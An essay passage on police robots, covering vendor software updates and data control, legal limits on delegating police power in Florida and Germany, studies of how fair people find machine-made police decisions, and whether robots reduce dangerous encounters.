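A vendor's remote update to a police robot can have the same effect as an order from the police chief. Suppose the vendor gets complaints about false alarms and raises the threshold for reporting a person in a closed garage. The next night, the police receive half as many alerts. Some burglars now go unnoticed, and so do some homeless people who were only sleeping there. If the chief had told officers to ignore half of these alerts, the council could read the order, but the vendor may have recorded the change only as "improved detection".

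A city could require the vendor to announce each update and explain in plain words what it changes. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, but any change to what the robot reports could wait until the police had tested it on their own footage.

The city also needs to control the data. If the company stores the video, the police may have to ask it for evidence about their own work, and could lose access when the lease ends. The contract should give the city the records in a form it can use without the company's software. It should also specify whether the company may train new products on footage of residents, who have no contract with the company and may not know it has the footage.

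Vendors and the public can want different things. Guariglia told Digital Trends in 2021 that companies sold police robots mostly on "social media engagement and good press for your department". A company paid a fee for each alert would also have a reason to lower the robot's threshold for sending one. California law addresses this problem for red-light cameras by banning contracts that pay the supplier according to the number of tickets. It also allows only a government agency working with the police to operate the cameras. A city could write the same terms into a robot lease.

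Florida courts have considered how much of an officer's work a company may do. In Hollywood, Florida, the company that supplied red-light cameras chose which images to send to the police, and an officer approved each ticket with a click. A state appeals court ruled in 2014 that the city had unlawfully delegated its police power. But in 2018 Florida's Supreme Court allowed the supplier in another city, Aventura, to sort images under the city's written guidelines, as long as an officer decided whether to issue a ticket.

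A robot company that follows written guidelines and sends doubtful cases to the police would be in a similar position to Aventura's supplier. An AI filter that closes alerts before any officer sees them is harder to defend, because it may not follow written guidelines.

Germany's constitution limits delegation. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law reserves the regular exercise of sovereign powers, as a rule, for public servants who owe the state service and loyalty. German courts can be strict about private enforcement. In January 2020 Frankfurt's higher regional court ruled on a driver's €15 parking ticket. The city had put workers from a private company in uniform and used them to check parked cars. The court held that this was unlawful and that the city couldn't use the workers' findings as evidence.

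The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and a statute can lend public powers to a private person. The captain of a passenger plane, for instance, has legal powers to keep order on board. A German police force could therefore probably lease a robot as it might a car, provided that public servants decided what the robot enforced and judged each offence. Letting the company's staff choose which offences the police saw would be much riskier. If a private worker in a city uniform can't lawfully check parked cars in Frankfurt, a police badge is unlikely to make checks by the company's robot lawful.

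### Do people think robot policing is fair?

People generally see police decisions as less fair when a machine makes them, though the size of the difference depends on the task and on how the police use the machine. Researchers often assess this fairness through procedural justice, which concerns how an authority treats people, not whether they like the result. Its four parts are letting people give their side, treating everyone neutrally, showing respect and acting from trustworthy motives.

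Truelove and colleagues asked 292 drivers to compare police officers with AI cameras that detect phone use. The drivers rated officers as significantly fairer, especially for listening, respect and politeness, though the differences were small to moderate. A camera never talks to the driver, so it was unlikely to score well on listening. Treating everyone alike is the camera's strength, but that may not persuade drivers that it is fair. Truelove and colleagues cite earlier research in which British drivers found speed cameras unfair because they took no account of circumstances.

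Knowing whether an officer or an algorithm made a police decision can by itself change how people judge it. *Artificial fairness?* (2021), by Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which people read about a decision made by one or the other. They thought it less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm decided. But those who read about a successful use of an algorithm tended to trust the decision more, and people who trusted it more were also more supportive of police algorithms in general. Public support may therefore depend heavily on which stories people hear first, and many of the early success stories about police robots come from the companies that sell them.

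People also seem to object more to machines that exercise authority than to machines that watch. In a Polish survey of attitudes to humanoid robots guarding buildings, 40.8 percent accepted robots that detect threats, but 12 percent accepted robots that check documents, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Roboty humanoidalne w ochronie. Co akceptują Polacy?* (2026). Checking a document is often technically easier than recognising a threat, so respondents probably weren't judging what robots do well. They may have objected more to document checks because these require a person to obey the robot, rather than just walk past its camera.

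For *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues showed 1,194 Chinese police officers simulated videos of two humanoid robots. One did public relations and community work, and the other did surveillance, intelligence gathering and criminal investigation. The officers preferred the crime-fighting robot. Support for robots was higher among officers who knew more about AI, had more training in it, felt that their organisation backed its use, or were more confident in their own authority. Officers who already like AI may seek more training, so the result doesn't prove that training increases support.

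Residents might well prefer the other robot. Chen and colleagues describe the Chinese public as generally receptive, and cite a 2024 Ipsos poll that found 80 percent support for AI in China and 39 percent in Australia. But the poll measured support for AI in general, which may not extend from uses like translation apps to a robot that follows people home.

Reactions to Spot, the robot dog, depend heavily on the setting. Many people who saw videos of engineers kicking it felt sorry for "poor Spot". People reacted very differently when New York's police used the same kind of robot, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea*.

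In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report experiments in which people saw a smaller difference in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected a human to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI would let them speak. If the same is true of police robots, publishing low error rates might do more for public trust than giving the robot a friendlier voice.

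Communication can also change behaviour. In a large Queensland experiment that Truelove and colleagues describe, some drivers caught speeding by a camera received a letter based on procedural-justice principles. Drivers over 25 who received it were 11 percent less likely than a control group to speed again in the following year. Police could send a similar letter with a robot's record, explaining what the robot detected and how to reply.

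Making people feel fairly treated can hide a robot's mistakes. If half of its warnings are wrong but it gives them politely, fewer people may complain, and the police will lose one way of learning about the errors. A department should therefore check the error rate before it tries to make the robot more polite.

### Will people meet armed officers less often?

Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, argue that robots could help reduce police misconduct by reducing face-to-face encounters between police and the public. They think robots might also make policing more objective, but warn that unethical use could lead to new forms of abuse. Fewer encounters could be a large benefit in the United States, where routine traffic stops sometimes turn deadly. In 2021 the New York Times reported that over five years, American police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers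 who were neither wielding a gun or knife nor being pursued for a violent crime.

Police robots can reduce the number of stops officers make by sending letters instead, but they can also increase it by sending alerts that bring officers to the scene. Suppose police make 1,000 stops a month for minor traffic offences, and robots replace half of them with posted notices. If the same robots also send 20 alerts a day about suspicious behaviour or number plates, and each leads to a stop, they add 600 stops a month, bringing the total to 1,100. The new stops might also be more dangerous, because an officer who expects to meet a burglar will probably approach differently from one who has seen a broken tail light.

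Robots can more clearly reduce danger once an armed confrontation has begun, but a remote-controlled robot is enough for that, as in Sacramento County. Transcend Robotics, which makes robots that climb stairs and breach doors, told WORLD that 300 to 400 American law enforcement agencies use them, typically when someone has taken hostages or barricaded himself in.

Robots could leave a more complete record than officers do. An officer who lets a driver off with a friendly word may write nothing down, so nobody can check whether she forgives some kinds of people more often than others. A robot can log every detection, including those that police decided not to pursue, and an auditor could see from the log whom police let off. But a log contains only what the software was built to record, which might not include circumstances such as a boy's asthma attack.
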